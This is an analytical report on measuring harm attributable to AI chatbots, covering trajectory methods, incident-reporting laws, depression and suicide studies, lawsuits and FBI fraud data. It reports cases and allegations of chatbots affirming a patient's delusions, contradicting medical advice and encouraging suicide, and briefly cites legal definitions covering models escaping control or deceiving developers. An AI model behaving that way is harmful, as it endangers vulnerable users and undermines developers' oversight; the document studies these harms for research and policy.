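The databases supply only a minimum for the harm estimate. A language model checks whether each entry matches the question, and the program returns no result if it finds fewer than three full matches in either period. On two test questions, the model's judgments agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, though only three or four people rated each question.

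Dividing each period's harm by its exposure gives a rate of harm for that period. The two trends place the question in one of four categories, which Mengesha and colleagues call trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm needs urgent investigation and perhaps regulation. A mitigating harm suggests that safeguards are working but still need monitoring. If harm is concentrating, fewer people face a growing danger, so measures aimed at that group make more sense than general ones. A receding harm may need no new measures.

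Because the estimates are rough, the analyst also gives each one an uncertainty factor, $u$. A factor of 1.5 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. A computer repeatedly draws possible values from

$$X=\bar{X}\,e^{\sigma Z},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln u}{1.96}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the estimate and $Z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. It classifies every draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

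In an invented example, conversations with a chatbot rise from 1 million to 2 million and harmful replies rise from 1,000 to 1,500, so harm per conversation falls by a quarter. With an uncertainty factor of 1.2 for the conversations and 1.5 for the harmful replies, harm per conversation falls in 77% of draws, rises in 15% and stays flat in 8%. The method subtracts the 15 from the 77 and treats only the resulting 62% as classifiable. It splits that 62% in the ratio 77 to 15, which gives 52% for mitigating and 10% for escalating, and leaves the other 38% unclassifiable. The subtraction is a sensible precaution because it would leave nothing to classify if harm per conversation were as likely to have risen as fallen.

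The method takes only one to two hours per question and can work despite some bias in the data. If a source misses 90% of harms in both periods, the trend is still correct. But if it misses 90% in the first period and 80% in the second, harm appears to double when nothing has changed. The growing media interest that Atherton describes would have this effect on news-based counts. The uncertainty factors are also the analyst's own judgments, and the method misses any harm that rises sharply and falls back within one period.

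The method measures whether AI-related harm per exposure is rising or falling. Its main limit for attribution is that it doesn't estimate how much harm would occur without AI. The trajectory would be the same whether the 1,500 harmful replies went to people who would all have been safe without the chatbot or to people who would have found the same advice through a web search. A harm could even be escalating while the product prevented more cases than it caused. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis has to subtract the harm that AI avoids by displacing other causes.

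### Two missing denominators

In two of their examples, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend at all, mainly because nobody knows how much exposure there was.

The first question is how many large financial firms suffer data breaches when attackers use AI against them. The best source was the annual breach report from Verizon, a telecoms company. Each report covers November to October. Between the 2024 and 2025 periods, recorded breaches in the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, while those at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Firm size was also unknown for most of the breaches.

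The denominator should be the number of attempted attacks, but firms seldom report failed ones. Among the large firms, 87% of recorded incidents in the first period and 96% in the second were breaches, so unsuccessful attacks almost certainly went unrecorded. Attackers also don't disclose their use of AI, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve it. If so, hardly any attacks without AI remain as a comparison group.

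The other example concerns people whom police wrongly arrest after facial-recognition software misidentifies them. The AIID had six matching entries for each of 2022 and 2024, but the 2022 entries covered six people and the 2024 entries covered between 15 and 71. (The question as written was about 2024 and 2025.) The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024. These counts include only arrests that reached a court or a newspaper.

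Calculating a risk requires the number of arrests that began with a facial-recognition match. The nearest official figure is about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of this work, and nobody keeps a full tally of their searches. Mengesha and colleagues instead used the share of jurisdictions whose police have the software. They extrapolated from a study that found 54 of 268 sampled cities used it in 2020, and estimated the share at 27% in 2024, with a range of 20% to 41%. That share would stay the same if every department that already had the software doubled its searches.

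### Company logs and population surveys

Chatbot companies have better records of exposure than police departments. Their logs can show who used which model, when and for how long. They may also contain the conversations, which no survey could reconstruct.

AI companies' usage logs cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A company can compare heavy users with light ones, but heavy users may be lonelier or sicker to begin with. It also can't easily tell a user who died from one who lost interest, since both stop logging in.

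One company's logs also don't record what its users do elsewhere. In OpenAI's logs, someone who leaves ChatGPT for a companion app appears to have reduced their exposure. This matters more as users spread across more companies. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% at the start of 2024 to 60% by the end of 2025.

General surveys include non-users, so they can show how exposure differs between groups. A study based only on usage logs would over-represent educated people, because they use AI more. They also tend to be healthier regardless of AI use, which could make AI look safer than it is.

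Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes, so a researcher can learn how many Americans use chatbots and how many are depressed, but not whether they are the same people. Adding a health question to the existing AI survey would help only with common conditions, because a harm that affects 1% of people a year would produce about 12 cases among its 1,163 adults, too few to compare users with non-users.

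### What companies must report

The new AI laws that require companies to report incidents do not solve the problem, because they cover mainly severe events and most of what companies report stays confidential.

Under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems go to national authorities, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, no rule required anyone to combine these reports or make them public, and that the definition of a serious incident excluded many harms most people consider serious.

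California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

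Under the law, a critical safety incident can be harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have behaved in one of a few specified ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law also covers deaths and injuries that result from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

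This definition excludes nearly all the harm that an attributable fraction measures. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides, each would be a separate incident with one death, and the developer would probably not have to report any of them. Voice-cloning scams that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people would cost $2 billion without a single reportable incident. CalMatters (2025) also reports critics' complaint that the law ignores AI that governments use to profile people or accuse them of fraud, a form of ambient exposure.

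New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The state has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

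Members of the public can also submit reports in California, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. California and New York both exempt the reports from public-records laws. Instead, each state will publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The summaries will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Even a complete summary would give the number of incidents but not the amount of use that produced them.

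In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The recommendations are not yet law and mostly concern catastrophic risks. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials see patterns across states, but it would not give independent researchers any data.

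Cars are the main exception to all this, because US regulators have required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021.

### Access, registries and record linkage

Parikh and colleagues call for mandatory data sharing, independent audits, ways for researchers to use company data without invading people's privacy, and registries of AI exposure. Government-mandated reporting already gives researchers independent access to data on medicines and pollution.

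The strongest objection to data-sharing is that people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If they knew that researchers might read their conversations, some would stop asking for help, so the study itself could do harm. Researchers may not need to read the conversations, because they could send their analysis to the company, which would run it under an independent auditor's supervision and return only totals. Small totals may still identify someone, for example if a table shows that one 16-year-old user in a small town attempted suicide.

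An exposure registry would enrol people because they use AI, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and then follow their health. This would avoid the main bias of incident databases, but a registry of users alone would lack a comparison group. It would also need to be very large to study rare harms, since 100,000 people would have only about 14 suicides a year at the US rate. A much smaller registry could study depression and fraud losses because they are more common.

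Record linkage joins records that already exist, which avoids the cost of following people over time. Linking every user's account to the death register would be a drastic intrusion, but a case-control design needs only a fraction of the accounts. A health agency could take 1,000 people who died by suicide and 4,000 similar people who did not, and mix the names so that a company could not tell who had died. An independent body would then ask each company how much those 5,000 people had used its chatbot before a given date, and which model they had used. After matching the answers to the outcomes, it would delete the names and release the totals. The results would include both quantities in Miettinen's formula, the share of cases that were exposed and an estimate of the relative risk.

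Even this design would give every company a list of names, and it would miss people who use a false name or share an account. Missed matches can shrink the estimate considerably. In the earlier example of teenagers in hospital for self-harm, if linkage found only half of the daily users in both the case and control groups, the odds ratio would fall from 2 to 1.75 and the attributable fraction from 20% to about 9%.

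It would be much cheaper to add questions about AI to health surveys that already record income, illness and mood. Parikh and colleagues expect that existing international monitoring could include AI exposure at modest extra cost. They suggest checking people's answers against data that smartphones record automatically, because people estimate their own use poorly. A survey of the same 30,000 people each year could show whether chatbot use came before or after depression, but it would be too small to study suicide.

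## Self-harm and depression among chatbot users

The most widely quoted figure on chatbots and suicide comes from OpenAI's own logs. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies this percentage to 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week.

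The figure measures distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. It would be the same whether the chatbot had calmed all of those people or made them all worse. Suicidal thoughts are also common with or without chatbots. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many users who are suicidal.

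The figure is also an imprecise measure of distress. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that its detector has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of users are suicidal in a given week, and that the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.07% of everyone else. It will then flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those will be false alarms. It will also miss suicidal users who never mention it to ChatGPT.

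### Multiplying deaths by the share of users

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, roughly estimated how many people talk to ChatGPT before dying by suicide (Fortune, 2025). He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and killed themselves anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* used his figure to warn that up to 1,500 people a week may be at risk.

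Multiplying the number of suicides by the share of people who use a product gives the number of users who died by suicide, if users do so at the same rate as everyone else. These 1,500 deaths are AI-involved at most, since some of the users may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. Estimating how many are AI-attributable also requires a relative risk (RR) that reflects only the effect of ChatGPT, and Miettinen's formula gives very different answers depending on the RR.

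| Causal RR among users | Users who died, per week | AI-attributable deaths, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 750 |

In the first row, ChatGPT saves as many users as die. Altman's remark is true of the people who died, but his method does not count people who are alive because of a conversation with ChatGPT.

The product also grows as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots are harmless. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which around half of American adults used chatbots. The United States has about 48,800 suicides a year, so Altman's method would now give about 24,400 deaths a year among American users. It would have given almost none for 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

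### Better responses in many more conversations

Mengesha and colleagues counted chatbot responses instead of deaths. In the estimates described earlier, relevant American conversations tripled to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, while "undesired" responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. The rate of undesired responses per conversation therefore fell to about 57% of its earlier level (1.7/3).

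These totals depend on several extrapolations. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the missing months by linear interpolation, assumed that 18% of users were American, and divided by OpenAI's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gives 140 × 0.18/0.75, or about 34 million, American users of any chatbot in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation every week, and that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

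The calculation applies the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published only in October 2025, to every week of both years, so the threefold rise in conversations comes entirely from the rise in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, the true rise was larger.

The percentages of undesired responses come from OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult conversations, and the company warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high.

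This would not affect the trend if the tests exaggerated errors equally for every model, but OpenAI's own results differ on how much the models improved. The fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared the October model's responses with those of GPT-4o, the default model for most of the period, found only 52% fewer undesired responses. A reduction of that size would leave 29% of responses undesired in the last three months of 2025 instead of 8%. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, the rate for the whole year would then be about 0.7 times its 2024 level. The responses probably improved, but perhaps by much less than the main estimate suggests.

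Estimating cases of self-harm from chatbot responses also requires knowing how often a bad response leads to an episode that would not otherwise have occurred, and how often a good one prevents an episode. Nobody has measured either rate. Suppose that one in 1,000 bad responses causes an episode and one in 1,000 good responses prevents one. The 4 million bad responses in 2025 would have caused 4,000 episodes and the 8 million good ones would have prevented 8,000, so chatbots would have reduced self-harm by 4,000 episodes. If three in 1,000 bad responses caused an episode, chatbots would instead have increased self-harm by 4,000 episodes.

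### A survey of AI use and depression

Depression is common enough to study with ordinary surveys. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers collected from 20,847 people in April and May 2025. It measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms. About 10.3% of respondents used AI daily. Of these, 32.0% scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the others. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

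If one treats 1.29 as a causal relative risk, Levin's formula gives an attributable fraction of 2.9%. This is somewhat too high even if the association is entirely causal, because 1.29 is an odds ratio. With a quarter of the comparison group depressed, it corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.20. Daily users made up 688 of the 5,485 depressed respondents, or 12.5%, so Miettinen's formula gives 2.1% using the relative risk of 1.20.

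But the association may not be causal. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with depression leading to more AI use. In the raw counts, the two groups would have the same rate of depression if just 3% of the depressed respondents (165 of 5,485) used AI daily only because they were depressed.

Some people may turn to chatbots because they are already struggling with their mental health. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, the British charity Samaritans reports that more people are using chatbots for their mental health, often because they face long waits for treatment on the National Health Service. A survey taken at one moment can also be analysed with chatbot use as the outcome. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* does this, treating depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts as possible predictors of using AI for mental health support.

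Confounding could also produce the difference. For a relative risk of 1.20, the E-value is only 1.7, so a fairly weak unmeasured factor would be enough to explain it. An obvious candidate is earlier psychiatric illness, which Perlis and colleagues could not adjust for. They could rule out that daily AI users simply spend more time online, because AI use was not correlated with social media use in the survey and adjusting for social media use did not change the result.

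In the survey, people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher for depressive symptoms than people who never used it, while those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher. If AI use caused depression, one would expect the heaviest users to have the most symptoms, but the difference between the two groups of users is well within chance, so this is only weak evidence against a causal effect. When Perlis and colleagues separated personal, work and school use, only personal use was significantly associated with symptoms. This would make sense if companionable conversations were harmful, and equally if unhappy people sought them out.

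The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64, whose odds were 54% higher with daily use. The association was not significant among 18- to 24-year-olds, but only 214 of them used AI daily. The survey included nobody under 18, although much of the public concern is about teenagers.

### Following the same people over time

Reverse causation is less of a problem if researchers measure AI use first and depression later. Largely the same team did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), a target trial emulation, which uses survey data to imitate a randomised trial. They found no significant effect of frequent AI use on later depression.

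| | Survey | Emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to May 2025 | June 2024 to January 2025 |
| Exposure | AI use at least daily | AI use at least several times a week |
| Share exposed | 10.3% | 15.0% |
| Depression measured | At the same time as AI use | At a later follow-up |
| People | 20,847 | 3,109 followed up, out of 19,099 |
| Result for exposed people | Odds ratio 1.29 (1.15 to 1.46) | PHQ-9 score lower by 0.18 points (from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher) |

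Perlis and colleagues, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, suggest that confounding may have produced the earlier association, and that any effects across the population are likely to be modest on average. The claim about modest average effects is well supported. Confounding is a plausible explanation, but the two results are compatible even if the association in the survey is entirely causal.

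The reason is that the two studies define exposure differently. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at least several times a week used it daily. If daily use raises the PHQ-9 score by about 1 point, roughly as in the survey, and less frequent use has no effect, the frequent users in the emulated trial would score about half a point higher on average. That difference is inside the confidence interval.

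The interval can be roughly converted into an attributable fraction. In the survey, a 1.1-point difference in average score corresponded to a 6.1-percentage-point difference in the share of people with at least moderate depression. At that ratio, the interval runs from a share about 5 percentage points lower among frequent users to one about 3 points higher. Since 15% of people were frequent users, the attributable fraction would lie between about −3% and 2%. Frequent AI use could therefore have slightly reduced or slightly increased depression, but the result is hard to reconcile with it having caused a large share of adult depression in 2024.

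This conclusion depends on the 3,109 people who returned, and 84% of participants did not. Weighting can correct for differences that researchers recorded at the start, but not for what happened to people afterwards. Suppose that 30% of frequent users and 25% of other people were depressed at follow-up, and that 12% of depressed frequent users returned, compared with 16% of everyone else. Among those who returned, 24% of the frequent users and 25% of the others would be depressed, so a real harm would not appear in the data. There is no evidence that people dropped out in this way, but with so many missing, a small difference in return rates would be enough to hide a harm.

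The design also takes people's AI use as it was at the start of the study. If a chatbot had already made someone depressed, that person would begin with a high score, and the study could detect only further change. The follow-up was also short, with less than seven months between the first and last interviews.

An average can barely change even when a few people are severely harmed. If AI raised the symptom scores of 1% of frequent users by 15 points, enough to turn mild symptoms into severe ones, and did not affect the rest, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.15 points. If 15% of the people who returned were frequent users, there were about 470 of them, and only about five would have suffered this harm. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups in which the effect differed and found no significant variation, but no method could reliably find a pattern in five people. They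 acknowledge that they cannot exclude substantial effects in a very small subset.

### How much people use AI, and for what

The way a survey defines exposure can change its result. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people using a questionnaire that measures distress from psychosis-like experiences. Those who had ever used generative AI scored 13.9 on average and those who never had scored 13.1, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the 13% of users who used it at least several times a day averaged 21.8, compared with 12.7 for other users. Reverse causation is a serious possibility here too, since people with unusual beliefs may have more to discuss with a chatbot.

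*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. The association was weaker for companionship than for programming. Programming with AI seems unlikely to cause more depression than using it for companionship, so these associations may partly reflect which students choose each use.

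### What a randomised trial adds

Random assignment rules out reverse causation only for the factors that researchers assign. In a four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. All nine groups used the chatbot.

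On average, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it, but not depression.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on the chatbot more, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. This result attracted the most concern, but it is observational because participants chose how long to talk. Their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Loneliness could have led to longer conversations as easily as it could have resulted from them.

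The randomised comparisons found small differences in loneliness. At a given amount of daily use, people who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, and people who used either voice were less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04. But the voices also affected how long people used the chatbot. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and used text for 4.4. If longer use increases loneliness, time is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the engaging voice's effect. A developer choosing between that voice and text would need to know the whole effect.

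The British experiments by Kirk and colleagues also found little average effect on emotional health. Neither team's results give an attributable fraction for depression, but both suggest that a few minutes of conversation a day does not greatly change the average adult's emotional state within a month. The results are less informative about teenagers, people in crisis or people who talk to a companion for hours.

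Some chatbots may also reduce depression. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomised trial that suggested a benefit from a chatbot trained to discuss mental health symptoms. General-purpose chatbots may not have the same effect, but a national estimate that treated all chatbots as one exposure would have to include such benefits.

Newer research follows people for longer but has not yet settled the question. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students in China three times. It adjusted for depression at each survey to separate loneliness from general distress, and it describes its results as predictive associations. If chatbots affect loneliness partly by changing students' mood, this adjustment removes some of that effect.

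### Death registers and inquests

Researchers studying suicide need detailed records of deaths, which take years to complete. In July 2026, the UK's confidential inquiry into suicide published *Provisional patient suicide data (2012-2025)*, but its most recent year of comprehensive data was still 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The inquiry covers only people who had contact with mental health services in the year before they died, so it would miss those who turned to a chatbot instead, one of the most important groups for this question.

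Coroners' statistics are more current but easy to misread. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that coroners in England and Wales recorded 5,298 suicide conclusions in 2025, the most since the series began in 1995. The statistics count conclusions in the year the inquest ends, and some of the people died in earlier years, so faster inquests could produce a record total without any change in suicides. The number of conclusions also fell for women while it rose for men. People may well link the record to chatbots because lawsuits against chatbot companies multiplied in the same year.

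Individual inquests provide details that the totals lack. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises one from March 2026 into the death of a man who had used ChatGPT. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, read the man's exchanges with the chatbot and observed that it had expressed concern about his questions but had not stopped the conversation. Wilkinson said he was worried about the impact of AI but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. His findings establish that the man used ChatGPT and how it responded, but not whether he would have lived without it.

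Researchers could search such records systematically. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System holds narratives of individual deaths, drawn from police, coroner and medical examiner reports. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) sorted the online activities in these narratives into 12 themes, and a similar study could identify chatbot use. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (2026) tested whether language models could score the narratives, which would make it practical to search many of them. It used records from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

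Even without a comparison group, a search like this could set an upper limit on the share of deaths caused by chatbot conversations if investigators examined every phone. If they found conversations about suicide with a chatbot in 5% of cases, those conversations could have caused at most 5% of the deaths, unless they also affected people who did not take part in them. But investigators do not always look, so the share in the narratives would be too low to serve as a limit. To estimate the actual share, researchers would also need to know how often similar people who did not die had such conversations.

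### Case histories and lawsuits

A case history can show how a chatbot might contribute to harm. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. As the title indicates, a drug had set off the episode. The drug and the chatbot may have caused it together, or the drug alone may have been enough.

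Many of the lawsuits also involve another possible cause. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness does not count against his claim, because the harm might not have happened without the chatbot either.

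Lawsuits have continued to accumulate. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. In June 2026, a Canadian mother brought a similar case over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). On 16 October 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in these suits are allegations, and settlements leave causation undecided, as happened when Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health.

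The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots cause, because lawyers and families select the cases. Biometric Update's *Calls for chatbot age assurance increase as allegations of self-harm, psychosis grow* describes seven suits that lawyers filed on one day to show the variety of people affected, so the plaintiffs are not a representative sample. Other families may never look at the victim's conversations. Around half of American adults use chatbots, so thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and a few dozen cases could arise by coincidence.

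The contents of the conversations are much better evidence than the number of cases. If a transcript shows a chatbot arguing against a person's wish to seek help, coincidence is a less convincing explanation for the harm. Evidence like this can support a claim even though the relative risk for depression in the survey, about 1.2, is far below the threshold of 2 that some courts apply to statistical evidence. It would also establish that chatbots can cause such harm, which is possible even if the average effect is near zero.

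Researchers can also use the cases to decide which exposure to study. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people in the best-known suicide cases often confided in chatbots over thousands of messages, and that some models' responses got worse as conversations grew longer. None of the depression studies isolated this kind of use. A cohort study could compare people who have very long, emotional conversations with people who use the same chatbot as often but more briefly. A developer could also randomly vary how its chatbot responds when such a conversation continues for hours.

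## Fraud losses

The first official American figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. A new label, "AI related", was applied to 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

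| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | 63 | $10.1 million | 37.9% |
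| All complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals take over or imitate a company email account to divert payments. The table omits some of the FBI's categories, such as personal data breaches, which had 1,204 AI-related complaints and $18.8 million in losses. The FBI's own breakdown by type omits about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints and $95 million of the losses.

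### What the label covers

The FBI applies the label if the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The figures therefore depend on what complainants wrote. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund could get the label even if the scammers used no AI. The copyright row may include complaints that an AI company copied someone's work, which is not fraud in the usual sense.

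The opposite mistake, overlooking AI that was involved, is probably more common. A good voice clone sounds like the victim's relative, and an email from a language model looks like any other email, so many victims never learn that AI was involved. The FBI infers this because people lost more than $8 billion to investment scams, but complainants connected only $632 million of it with AI. The inference is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the other scams may not have used AI.

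The label also can't yet show a trend, because the FBI did not use it before 2025. Later counts may rise simply because news about deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) leads more victims to mention AI.

### Victims who never complain

Most victims of fraud do not report it. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about businesses. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a rate of 14%, from a 2017 national survey of reporting to law enforcement. It therefore multiplies the FBI's loss figure of $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. The 4.8% rate would give $18.6 billion, nearly as much as all the losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

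Both rates describe people, so applying them to money is risky. Suppose that 90 of 100 victims lose $500 each and the other ten lose $50,000 each. If 10% of the first group and half of the second complain, there are 14 complaints, a reporting rate of 14%. But those complaints cover $254,500 of the $545,000 lost, so reported losses should be multiplied by 2.1, not 7.1. People who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, which would inflate the $6.3 billion figure. The figure may still be too low overall, because it excludes victims who complained without realising that AI was involved.

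Under-reporting affects the attributable fraction less than the dollar total. If victims report the same proportion of AI-involved losses as of other losses, AI's share of reported losses matches its share of all losses. The proportions could differ, though, because people may find it easier to admit falling for a convincing copy of a daughter's voice than for a clumsy email.

The AI figure also overlaps with the other categories. In the press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates total losses from all online scams and crimes, then says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The total already includes the complaints labeled as AI-enabled, so the $6.3 billion is not an additional loss.

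### From AI-involved to AI-attributable losses

SecureWorld (2026), a security news site, called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses from scams that involved AI. The losses attributable to AI could be much lower, because scammers would have taken some of the money without it.

Miettinen's formula can turn one into the other. Let $L$ be all losses, $s$ the share that is AI-involved, and $m$ the multiplier, meaning the losses from AI-assisted schemes divided by what those schemes would have taken without AI. Then

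$$\text{AI-attributable losses}=L\,s\,\frac{m-1}{m}$$

If AI saved the scammers work without increasing losses, $m$ is 1 and no losses are attributable to it. If AI raised losses in the affected schemes by a factor of 1.5, a third of the $893 million, or $298 million, is excess. If the factor is 3, the excess is $595 million.

The next table also varies the share of the $20.9 billion that involved AI. The 2% row allows for complaints that mention AI even though the scammers did not use it, and the 20% and 50% rows allow for AI use that victims did not notice. The results are only scenarios, because nobody has measured the share or the multiplier.

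| AI-involved share of losses | Multiplier 1.1 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.04 billion (0.2%) | $0.14 billion (0.7%) | $0.28 billion (1.3%) |
| 4.3% (FBI label) | $0.08 billion (0.4%) | $0.30 billion (1.4%) | $0.60 billion (2.9%) |
| 20% | $0.38 billion (1.8%) | $1.39 billion (6.7%) | $2.78 billion (13.3%) |
| 50% | $0.95 billion (4.5%) | $3.48 billion (16.7%) | $6.96 billion (33.3%) |

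The percentages are attributable fractions. The largest is more than 180 times the smallest, and the FBI's figures do not rule out either one. Above a multiplier of about 3, the share of scams that use AI matters more than the multiplier, because even an infinite multiplier would raise the attributable losses by at most half. A better estimate of that share would therefore be at least as valuable as a better estimate of how much AI helps.

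The scenarios also assume that AI-assisted scams do not replace other scams. Suppose a gang uses AI to take $3 million in a scheme that would otherwise have taken $1 million, but gives up a second scheme worth $500,000 to do so. AI has then added $1.5 million to total losses, not $2 million.

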